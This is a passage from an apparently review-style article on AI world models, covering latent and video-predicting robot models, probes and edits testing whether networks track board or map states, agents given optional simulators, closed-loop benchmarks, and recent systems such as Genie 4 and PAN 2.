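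V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action. The researchers also adapted Cosmos, an Nvidia world model that generates video, to the same robot. It took four minutes per action, even though it evaluated only a tenth as many candidates. Each predicted outcome therefore took about 0.3 seconds with Cosmos and 0.002 seconds with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos also failed every attempt to pick up and place an object. The timings are good evidence that latent prediction makes planning faster, although 16 seconds per action is still too slow for most practical work.

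In a separate experiment, Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model. They used a small network to translate the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process like tokens, and trained the combined model on captions and questions about images and videos. To measure the encoder's contribution, they paired the same 7-billion-parameter language model with four frozen encoders and trained each pair on the same 18 million examples. With V-JEPA 2, the model averaged 52.3 percent on seven tests of video understanding, compared with 49.1 percent for the best image encoder, even though V-JEPA 2 had learned without any text and two of the three image encoders had learned from captioned images. In a larger experiment with 88.5 million examples, the average reached 59.5 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for PerceptionLM, an earlier model that used a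 similar training method.

The language model reads only the encoder's description of a video and never consults the predictor that learned the effects of actions.

Two recent projects connect language more closely with prediction. *LaLa-World* (2026) uses natural language to describe actions to a latent world model, and its policy predicts future representations along with the robot's movements. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) uses JEPA representations to pass generated visual instructions to a robot model. It also makes controlled changes to scenes and instructions to identify robots that rely on shortcuts instead of understanding their instructions.

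### One network trained from scratch on text and images

Most networks that handle both text and images start from an already trained language model, which makes it hard to tell what the joint training added. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on web text, video, captioned images and recordings of moving robots. LeCun was one of the project's senior researchers.

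The networks learn text by ordinary next-token prediction. For images, a frozen encoder turns each frame into 256 vectors. The researchers mix these with random noise and train the network to predict the direction from the noise to the clean vectors, a form of diffusion called flow matching. To generate a frame, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions in 25 small steps. The total loss is

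L = L_text + 3 · L_image.

To test world modeling, the researchers gave the network four frames from a robot's camera and an action, and had it generate the view after the action. They wrote the action as ordinary text giving the distance and turn, so the network needed no special input. For planning, the network simulated 120 possible two-second routes and averaged the five whose final views looked most like a picture of the goal. The score was the distance between the planned route and the one the robot had originally taken. No robot drove the planned routes, so the test can't show whether they would have worked.

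The researchers began with 50 billion tokens of navigation data and tested different additions. Another 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved the plans moderately. The same amount of general data improved them more, and unlabeled video helped most. In a second experiment, they fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1 to 25 percent. Performance stopped improving at about 1 percent, or 2 billion tokens.

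Tong and colleagues conclude that world modeling emerges mainly from general training. Their first experiment supports this well, but the 1 percent figure understates how much the networks learned about actions. When the researchers reduced the navigation data, they replaced it with captioned images and with video clips whose captions described the action between one moment and the next. Another model wrote these action captions, about 12 million in all. A network trained on less navigation data was therefore trained on more actions described in words. Removing those clips as well would show how little action data is enough.

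The clips may also explain why the network could respond to typed commands such as "get out of the shadow!" by generating a suitable sequence of views. The paper gives examples but no success rate.

Training on images did little harm to the networks' ability to predict text. The researchers compared a network trained on 520 billion tokens of text with others trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video slightly improved predictions of web text similar to the training text. Adding captioned images made them slightly worse, probably because captions are written differently from web pages. On a collection of notes less like the training text, every network trained on mixed data did slightly worse than the one trained on text alone.

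Scale may be a bigger problem than interference, because as a network grows, the ideal amount of visual data increases faster than the ideal amount of text. The researchers estimate that going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters would multiply the ideal ratio of visual data to text by 51. The exponents they measured for a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, imply a factor of about 10. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the networks they trained.

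### World action models

World action models apply joint training to robots. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a vision-language-action model starts from a language model that can read images and learns only from the robot's actions. A world action model usually starts from a video generator and learns to predict future camera images as well as actions. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) explains that this combination is appealing because a video generator can show a robot carrying out an instruction but can't supply the motor commands, while a world model that takes actions as input can predict their results but can't choose among them.

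One example is DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). It predicts the next stretch of video and the matching movements together, using the camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own position. After the robot moves, real images replace the predicted ones, which stops errors from accumulating.

If o is the current image, l the instruction, v the future video and a the next series of movements, many of these models calculate

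p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) · p(a | o, l, v) dv.

The model first predicts video of a future that fits the instruction, then infers which movements would produce it. The video prediction isn't based on a given action. It shows what the robot should see if the task goes as it did in the demonstrations, whereas V-JEPA 2 predicts what a particular movement would cause. A model of this kind can generate video of success, but it can't compare a good movement with a bad one unless it also learns to predict video from a given action.

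Imagining the video takes time, and *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) notes that some models predict video only during training. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is enough by building several versions of one model on the same 5-billion-parameter video generator. Fast-WAM learns to predict video but skips this step when controlling the robot. Two other versions imagine the video, one together with the movements and the other before them. A fourth has the same design as Fast-WAM but learns only from the actions. The table also includes π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence.

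| Model | RoboTwin (two-armed tasks) | LIBERO (one-armed tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 79.8% | 96.9% |
| Fast-WAM trained on actions alone | 83.8% | 93.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Imagines video and movements together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Imagines video first | 91.3% | 98.0% |

Training the model to predict video raised success by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 points on LIBERO. The network and the demonstrations stayed the same, so the video training must have caused most of this difference. Generating video while the robot was working added little on average and slowed its responses. Fast-WAM, which skips this step, took 190 milliseconds to compute the robot's movements, while the version that generated video first took 810.

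The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in at least 90 percent of attempts, while both versions that imagined the video succeeded in 50 to 57 percent. Those two versions did better than Fast-WAM at moving a can to a pot.

Yuan and colleagues also had a real robot fold towels after 60 hours of demonstrations. The version trained on actions alone succeeded in 10 percent of attempts. The versions that learned to predict video did far better, and also beat a π0.5 with no earlier training on robots. However, the standard π0.5, which had that training, was faster and more reliable than any of them. Earlier training on robots can evidently make up for the lack of video prediction, at least on this task.

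### When imagining the future helps

RoboTwin and LIBERO test robots on the kinds of tasks and scenes they trained on. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in new scenes. They used Droid to train both Fast-WAM and a version that generates the video first, then tested them on three simulated and three real tasks.

| Model | New simulated scenes | New real scenes |
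|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Imagines video first | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| iWAM | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | 65.0% | not tested |

Without an imagined future, the robot often handled the wrong object or gave up after missing a grasp. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one in 80 percent of attempts but never all three. These failures were probably not because the researchers had copied Fast-WAM incorrectly, since their version scored 96.9 percent on LIBERO, close to the original's 97.6. The video generator produced plausible futures for the new scenes, so the network had useful knowledge about them, but the part that chose the movements could not access that knowledge from the current image alone.

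This limits what we can conclude from Yuan and colleagues' result. Training a robot to predict may be enough in familiar conditions, but in new ones the robot may also need to make predictions as it acts. The same could be true of terminal agents that learn to predict replies but never write their predictions down, since their tests mostly resemble their training.

Kapoor and colleagues designed iWAM to keep the benefit without the delay. A video generator normally turns noise into a predicted future through many small steps, and different noise leads to a different future. iWAM learns to replace those steps with a single one, and the robot chooses its movements from the network's internal activity during that step, without producing the video.

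During training, iWAM reverses the video generation process to find the noise that would have produced the demonstrated video. Random noise may instead lead to a future in which the robot grips a pair of tongs by the arms, while the demonstration shows it gripping them at the hinge. The model would then learn the wrong movements for that future. When controlling a robot, iWAM can start from any noise, since any plausible future will do. It responds about six times faster than the version that imagines the full video.

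*Dreaming when Necessary* (2026) lets the model choose when to predict the future, much like the text agents that choose how far to look ahead. This would save the most time for a robot that works mainly in familiar conditions.

### Where the gains come from

The prediction task and the search it makes possible are more likely causes of V-JEPA 2's results than the amount of training data, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Octo can't plan or learn from failed attempts the way V-JEPA 2 does. More data can't explain the results, because Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video before the researchers adapted it, many times more than V-JEPA 2, and Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, compared with 23,000 for V-JEPA 2's predictor.

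*Beyond Language Modeling* changed the data but kept the prediction task the same, so the gain in navigation came from the additional video. Text also improved navigation, but by less than video did.

The gain from video prediction in Fast-WAM is hard to interpret because the version trained on actions alone also started from the pretrained video generator, and training only on movements may have overwritten what the generator had learned. Training on any video might have preserved that knowledge, and the control suggested earlier, with video from other recordings, could show whether it does. The prediction task also does not explain all of Fast-WAM's lead over π0.5 on RoboTwin, since the version without it was already 4 points ahead.

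Only Dynalang's experiments directly tested the link with language, by moving the words from the policy into the world model. In the world action models, the instruction mainly selects the task, and there are signs that it has little effect on what the models do. Kapoor and colleagues also used LIBERO-PRO, which alters the familiar LIBERO tasks. When the instruction was reworded, the version that generates the video first still succeeded in 98.0 percent of attempts. When the instruction was changed to a different task, it succeeded in 23.6 percent, and no other model reached 25 percent. A robot that recognized the scene and repeated the movements it had practiced there would produce the same pattern.

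A better test of the link would put several tasks in every training scene, so that the robot could identify the right one only from the instruction. Researchers could then compare a model whose video predictions depend on the instruction with one that receives the instruction only when choosing movements. If the first model did better on new combinations of scenes and instructions, language would be improving the prediction as well as specifying the goal.

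## Tests of whether a model has and uses a world model

A robot that only repeats practiced movements can pass a familiar test, so a high success rate does not show that a system predicts anything. Researchers therefore ask separately whether a network represents the state of its environment and whether its decisions depend on that representation, or on a simulator it can consult. These questions can have different answers, because a network can represent its environment well and still lose track of its current position, and an agent can fail to use even a perfect simulator.

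### Reading and editing an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on transcripts of 20 million games made of random legal moves. The transcripts listed only the squares played, without showing the board or stating the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02 percent even when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

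To find out whether the network tracked the board, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's activations (the numbers it computes at one layer) and predicts something about the environment, here whether a square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, the simplest kind, only compute weighted sums of the activations. They got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong, while probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. A flexible probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, so the researchers also trained probes on a network with random weights. Those probes got more than 25 percent wrong, so the lower error on the trained network must have come mostly from what that network had learned.

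An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They chose one square, changed its color in the board that the probe reported, and adjusted the activations x to fit:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

L is the probe's error measured against the edited board, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The researchers repeated the edit at each later layer, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every missing or illegal move as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that can't arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorized moves for those boards, so this is good evidence that it computes its moves from the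 board.

The linear probes failed because they looked for each disc's color. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on up to 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 75 percent for colors. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong quantity.

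Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain all of its behavior. From about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation still changed its moves in the endgame, so the network probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

The basic result does not depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

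### A taxi that loses its place

Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will choose a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

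Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests and applied them to networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave the origin, the destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

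The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The taxi is in the same state after either route, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. A companion test checks whether the network treats different states differently. The detour test sometimes replaces the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, then checks whether the network can still complete a valid route.

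| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score (maximum 1) | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 6% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

Even the network trained on random walks completed only 51 percent of its routes when detours replaced 75 percent of its turns. The researchers also drew the map that its routes implied, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over their neighbors. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network had not recovered the street map.

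That conclusion now looks wrong for the network trained on random walks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could identify the intersection from the activations at least nine times out of ten. A probe given the taxi's state and a legal move predicted the correct next intersection 89 percent of the time.

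They also showed that the network uses the map. In one experiment they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. It never chose that turn without the edit, and edits toward random intersections worked only 8 percent of the time. A separate part of the activations encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had trouble reaching distant destinations.

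According to Beckmann and colleagues, the failures arise when the network loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for a different one can replace it. This happens mainly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1 percent of ordinary cases but 5.4 percent of cases in the map-drawing test. The compression test had a similar problem. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146, the network had placed the taxi correctly after both routes. The errors in the failed pairs came later, during long continuations.

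When the researchers reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with detours from 63 to 72 percent. Losing track of position therefore explains a good part of the failures, but the model still failed on many detours even with this correction.

The first study's conclusion holds up better for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 and 17 percent of the intersections in those networks, although the first study's probes had been right more than 90 percent of the time. The studies used different kinds of probe, and an average over examples gives most weight to the intersections that taxis visit most. Training data had the same effect in Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed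 the compression and detour tests, while one trained on random games did well on both. Skilled players and efficient drivers visit few of the possible states, which is also why simulators need examples of bad actions.

The training objective also affects how accurate a model's internal map is. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next latent state along with the next token. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this training raised the share of correctly recovered streets from 82 to 95 percent. Success with detours hardly changed, at 77.5 and 78.5 percent, even though the map was more accurate.

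The 2024 study also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often accepted different further statements after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. These models are now old, and the taxi case is a reason to treat such scores with caution. A low score shows that a model's answers are inconsistent, but finding the cause requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

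### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

Another way to test for a world model is to give the network a new task that depends on the same underlying state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planets. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

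F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

The network's force predictions were poor. Given these predictions, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) for one of them. Given the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law of gravitation every time.

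The test is partly unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could learn to predict orbits with little need to infer the mass. This can't explain why three of the five formulas left out the distance, which can be calculated directly from the coordinates the network received. The experiment shows that accurate orbit prediction did not prepare the network to predict forces, but not whether the network lacked the relevant quantities or failed to use them in the new task.

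An experiment by Vafa and colleagues suggests what such networks learn instead. When they trained an Othello network to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the information it needed for its original task. Beckmann and colleagues found a milder version of this in the taxi network, which stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. That network also has an accurate map, and the grouping helps it, because when it confuses two intersections that are stored close together, a turn that is legal at one is usually legal at the other.

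### Nine models with an optional simulator

If the world model is a separate component, researchers can observe whether the agent uses it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024, and the other seven date from 2025.

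The models did four agent tasks: crossing a grid without falling through the ice, finding a place in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes to their goals in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator for these tasks was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exact. The models also answered four sets of questions about space and movement in pictures, with the video generator Wan2.1 as the simulator. In one condition the simulator was hidden, and in another its use was optional. The agent tasks had a third condition, in which the models had to simulate before acting.

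| Model | Agent tasks solved, simulator hidden | Agent tasks solved, simulator optional | Agent tasks in which it simulated | Visual questions in which it simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% | 36.4% |
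| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% | 1.2% |

Six of the nine models did worse at the agent tasks when they could simulate. The paper's abstract reports declines of up to 5 percent, but Llama 4 Maverick, which simulated in almost every task, dropped by 8 points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved. The reported rates are consistent with 684 tasks per model, so gains of one or two points could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's gains were larger in the ice test (77 to 89 percent) and in Sokoban (6 to 14 percent), though each of those tests had only 64 tasks.

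The call rates below 1 percent all come from the visual questions, where five models almost never ran a simulation. Skipping it may have been sensible, since Wan2.1 sometimes produced confusing images and access to it changed no model's average accuracy by more than one point. The agent tasks are better evidence of a problem because the predictions there were always right.

The models misused about 15 percent of the predictions. GPT-4o helped sort these cases by cause. In the agent tasks, the models often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. On the visual questions, they tended to send vague requests and get ambiguous pictures back, and their reasoning became more confused.

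Tasks with more simulator calls had lower success rates, but hard tasks may have prompted more calls. The condition that required agents to simulate is more informative. Average success fell on all four agent tasks, and by more than when simulation was optional. Part of this decline may come from the limit on turns. In the paper's outline of the procedure, simulated steps count toward that limit just as real steps do, so frequent simulation leaves the agent fewer real moves.

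These results seem to conflict with the gains from simulation on websites and in the mock shop WebShop, but in those experiments the researchers' program decided when to simulate and how to use the result. The agents tested by Qian and colleagues had to make these choices themselves, guided only by instructions and examples.

### Training an agent to use its simulator

A later study, *World Models Meet Language Models* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2026), found that a newer model, Gemini-3-Flash, also often answered without using an optional video simulator, even when the instructions encouraged it. The questions were about mazes and box-pushing puzzles. Giving the model a video for every question did not reliably help and sometimes lowered its accuracy. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) likewise found that imagining new views of a scene for every question wastes computation and can mislead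 the model.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to decide when to simulate, whether to accept the video and how far to rely on it. They first trained it to imitate good examples. Then another model, which was given what really happened next, scored the smaller model's choices, with penalties for unnecessary simulations, accepting misleading videos and rejecting useful ones.

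| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Puzzles | Real-world videos |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 33.2% | 39.8% |
| Imitation only | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Full method | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Full method, always simulates | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Full method without checking the video | 65.3% | 64.8% |

The full method ran the simulator on 42.5 percent of the questions. Checking the video mattered more than choosing when to request one. The finished model accepted 92 percent of useful videos and 9 percent of badly corrupted ones, so it was responding to their content. The main comparisons don't include the finished model with its simulator disconnected, so they can't show how much of its accuracy came from the videos and how much from better reasoning about the original picture.

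Even an agent that consults its simulator at the right moments can choose badly if the predictions are wrong. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this in the strategy game Diplomacy, where a language model predicted the board after each of several candidate sets of orders. When the simulator also received the other players' orders, the agent gained more territory as it compared more candidates. Without those orders, comparing more candidates raised the predicted gains but not the actual ones. The agent was picking the orders whose gains the simulator overestimated most, the same error that misled agents trained on predicted research results.

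### Better-looking video and better decisions

A video generator can produce a good-looking video of a kitchen in which the robot's arm goes left after a command to go right. Benchmarks that score only the video's appearance will not detect this error. A closed-loop test instead has an agent act on the world model's predictions, observe the real result and plan again. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that such tests also reveal whether accumulating errors degrade the agent's control.

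*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on several video models. At each step the agent proposed several plans, the world model generated what the agent would see under each, and the agent carried out the plan with the best predicted result. The table shows results for Stable Video Diffusion, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, before and after training on recorded actions and the views that followed. A vision-language model proposed the plans.

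| Task | No world model | Video model as released | Video model trained on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 57.7% | 61.0% |
| Find the place shown in a photo | 35.4% | 40.3% | 43.1% |
| Explore a home and answer questions (score) | 45.7 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Manipulate objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 44.0% | 46.5% |

Prediction helped most when the agent only had to foresee how its view would change as it moved. In manipulation, the best result was four more successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the difficulty of predicting contact between objects. But when a weaker program proposed the movements, adding the same trained video model raised success in manipulation from 24.0 to 44.7 percent. Some of that gain may come from comparing several plans rather than from the predicted video. A control that compared the same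 plans without predicted video would show how much.

Success rose with what the researchers call controllability, which they measured by comparing the predicted view after an action with the real one. Models with more attractive video did not consistently produce more successes. This suggests that a prediction has to be accurate about the consequences of the particular action. Success at identifying objects also rose from 53 to 61 percent when the agent went from about 3 to 11 simulations per attempt.

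High visual quality in newer video models still doesn't guarantee usefulness. In *WorldArena* (2026), Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but showed little improvement on robot-specific measures. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a more direct check, RoboWM-Bench, which extracts the movements from a generated video and tests whether a robot can carry them out.

World models can also be useful for comparing robot policies before anyone runs them on a real robot. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real success rates across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.67 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated rates are right. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s results is

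simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points,

so a policy that always fails in reality would appear to succeed about 10 percent of the time. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data, the figure was 18 percent. Such a simulator can help to choose between policies, but it would be a poor judge of whether a weak one is safe to use.

### Combining the tests

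Each method answers a narrower question than whether a system "has a world model".

| Test | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information about the state | Whether decisions use it |
| Edited activations | Decisions depend on that information | Whether the network keeps track of it in unfamiliar situations |
| Compression and detours | Behavior is consistent with the true state | After a failure, which part of the network caused it |
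| New task based on the same state | The network can apply what it learned elsewhere | After a failure, whether the state was missing or unused |
| Fidelity score | Predictions match the environment for the tested actions | Whether an agent will request and follow them |
| Optional simulator | The agent chooses to simulate and does better | Whether the content of the predictions caused the gain |
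| Closed-loop success | The whole system works better with the world model | Whether the gain came from prediction or from comparing plans |

AgentWorldBench scores a simulator's replies, so a high score doesn't show that an agent uses them. The forecasts that the Qwen model writes in its reasoning don't show this kind of use either, because an agent can state a correct forecast and choose its command for some other reason.

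Researchers could test whether the agent on the crowded server uses its forecasts by replacing them in some runs with plausible forecasts from a different server. The number of calls and the amount of text would stay the same, so any difference from runs with the true forecasts would come from the content. If the agent chose the same commands either way, it was not using the forecasts. If its commands changed but it solved just as many tasks, it was using them without benefit. For a network with an internal world model, researchers could instead edit the activations that encode free disk space to indicate too little space for the full library, then check whether the agent stops installing it.

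## Signs of integration, and what released systems show

Most of the tests described so far require access to a network's weights or control over the messages between its parts. Companies seldom give outsiders either, so outsiders usually have to judge a released system from technical reports, product pages and demonstrations. A system is integrated if its language model and world model exchange information and its decisions measurably depend on that exchange. The dependence is harder to check than the exchange. For example, a language model can write prompts for a video generator without the resulting videos changing any of its decisions.

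### Seven signs, from weakest to strongest

The following ranking is a synthesis of the experiments in earlier sections, not an established standard. It starts with the sign that proves least.

1. The developer discloses a channel between the two models, or states that they share weights. Anyone can check this in a technical report or in published code. It establishes only that one model could influence the other. Fast-WAM's weights had learned to predict video, for example, yet in new scenes the robot chose its movements as if they had not.

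2. Information flows both ways. The evidence would be logs in which the language model sends a request and the simulator's answer enters its context. An agent can still ignore the answer. The sign also undercounts jointly trained networks, which have no messages to log.

3. The agent consults the simulation when it helps. Researchers would compare how often it simulates on tasks where a forecast changes the best action and on tasks where it doesn't. The overall rate says little, since Qian and colleagues found one model that simulated in nearly every task and did worse for it.

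4. Decisions change with the prediction. The measurement is the share of decisions that change when researchers replace a forecast with a plausible false one. Language models choose partly at random, so the experiment needs a baseline. If 30 percent of decisions change after the swap and 25 percent change when the agent simply runs again with the same forecast, the content accounts for about five points.

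5. An ablation lowers task success, whether researchers disconnect the world model or leave the prediction task out of training. Removing a component often removes computation or training as well, so the comparison needs a control such as the random rewards that Che and colleagues used.

6. The gain survives in unseen environments. This means repeating the ablation somewhere that neither model trained on. A high success rate there is not enough, because it may come from the language model's general knowledge. Outsiders also have trouble confirming that an environment is new when the training data are secret.

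7. Leading general models use the combination by default. Usage records could reveal how often a simulator runs during ordinary requests, and training documentation could reveal whether the standard model learned to predict its environment. Simulation costs money, so a company that runs it on every request probably finds it useful. It may also be an attractive feature that changes few decisions, which is why this sign means little without an ablation.

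Systems may show these signs in a different order. For example, a jointly trained network can pass an ablation without exchanging any messages. A product can also exchange thousands of messages that nobody has tested. The swapped forecast and the ablation most closely match the definition of integration, and transfer and default use indicate how widely it has spread.

### Genie 4: a language model that directs a simulation

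Google DeepMind introduced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. It generates worlds that people explore with a keyboard and change by typing, for example to alter the weather or add a character. The developer version produces 24 frames per second with matching sound, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*.

According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni keeps the simulation close to how the real world looks and behaves, while other Gemini models supply reasoning that helps keep it coherent. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash also watches the scene, breaks a task into steps, checks whether each step has succeeded, and revises the plan if the user intervenes.

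Information therefore appears to flow both ways, with Gemini sending Genie instructions and receiving video back. But Gemini only decides what should happen next inside the simulation, which makes Genie a better simulator. Google has not shown that Genie makes Gemini a better agent, which would require Gemini to choose different actions in a real environment because of Genie's predictions.

A robotics experiment comes nearer to this. Google DeepMind had Gemini 4 Argon write a detailed plan for a task and pass the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation ran. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reports that Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo played checkers in the demonstration.

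The captions make the result hard to interpret. If a caption describes the robot picking up a piece and moving it, a good video model will show this whether or not the real Apollo could do it, so the simulation illustrates the plan without testing it. Google's earlier work with Genie 3 avoided this problem. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that the simulator responded only to an agent's actions and had no information about the agent's goals, so the agent had to reach them by acting.

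One way to separate the two cases would be to include a step that should fail, such as lifting a piece glued to the board. A simulator useful for planning should show the gripper slipping. If it shows a successful lift, the simulation adds no information to the caption Argon wrote.

Accounts of how long Genie 4 can run differ. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reported at the launch that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3. Google DeepMind described a few minutes of continuous interaction. When Genie 4 opened to AI Ultra subscribers on November 18, Google's model page gave about one minute, according to Mynavi News. Users who wanted longer sessions could choose Genie 3, whose limit had just risen from 60 seconds to three minutes. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing how long a scene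 stays consistent with how long a session is allowed to last.

Google DeepMind also acknowledges that details and objects can drift, especially in long sessions and after several complex edits. A change in the color of a wall would not affect a plan, but if a checkers piece drifts by one square, the legal moves change and every later step of the plan may be wrong.

Google DeepMind lists these limitations, but its presentation of Genie 4 gives no success rates and doesn't compare the system's performance with the Gemini models switched on and off. A simple test would be to run the same hundred multi-step scenes with and without Gemini 3.8 Flash and count how many end as requested. This would show only whether the language model helps the simulation, not the reverse.

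### PAN 2: a world model that outsiders can take apart

The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi launched PAN 2, from Eric Xing's team, on November 11, 2026. Given an initial scene and a written description of an action, PAN 2 generates a video predicting what may happen next. A language model writes a timed account of the events, and a video model renders it.

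WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), from the Emirates' state news agency, explains that the system first predicts changes in an internal representation of the world and then reconstructs what an observer would see, so researchers can check the prediction against reality. A written account of the prediction also helps them locate an error, such as a video in which a glass survives a fall onto a stone floor. If the glass also survives in the written account, the language model made the wrong prediction, but if it shatters there, the video model failed to render a correct one.

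The institute calls the intended use "simulative reasoning", in which an agent simulates the outcome of an action before taking it. The first version of the model was tested this way, with a separate agent using it as a sandbox for choosing its next action (MBZUAI, 2025). The gains in task success mentioned earlier come from that test and can't be assumed to hold for PAN 2. For the new model, WAM reports advanced results on several benchmarks, covering qualities such as physical consistency and the persistence of objects, but gives no scores.

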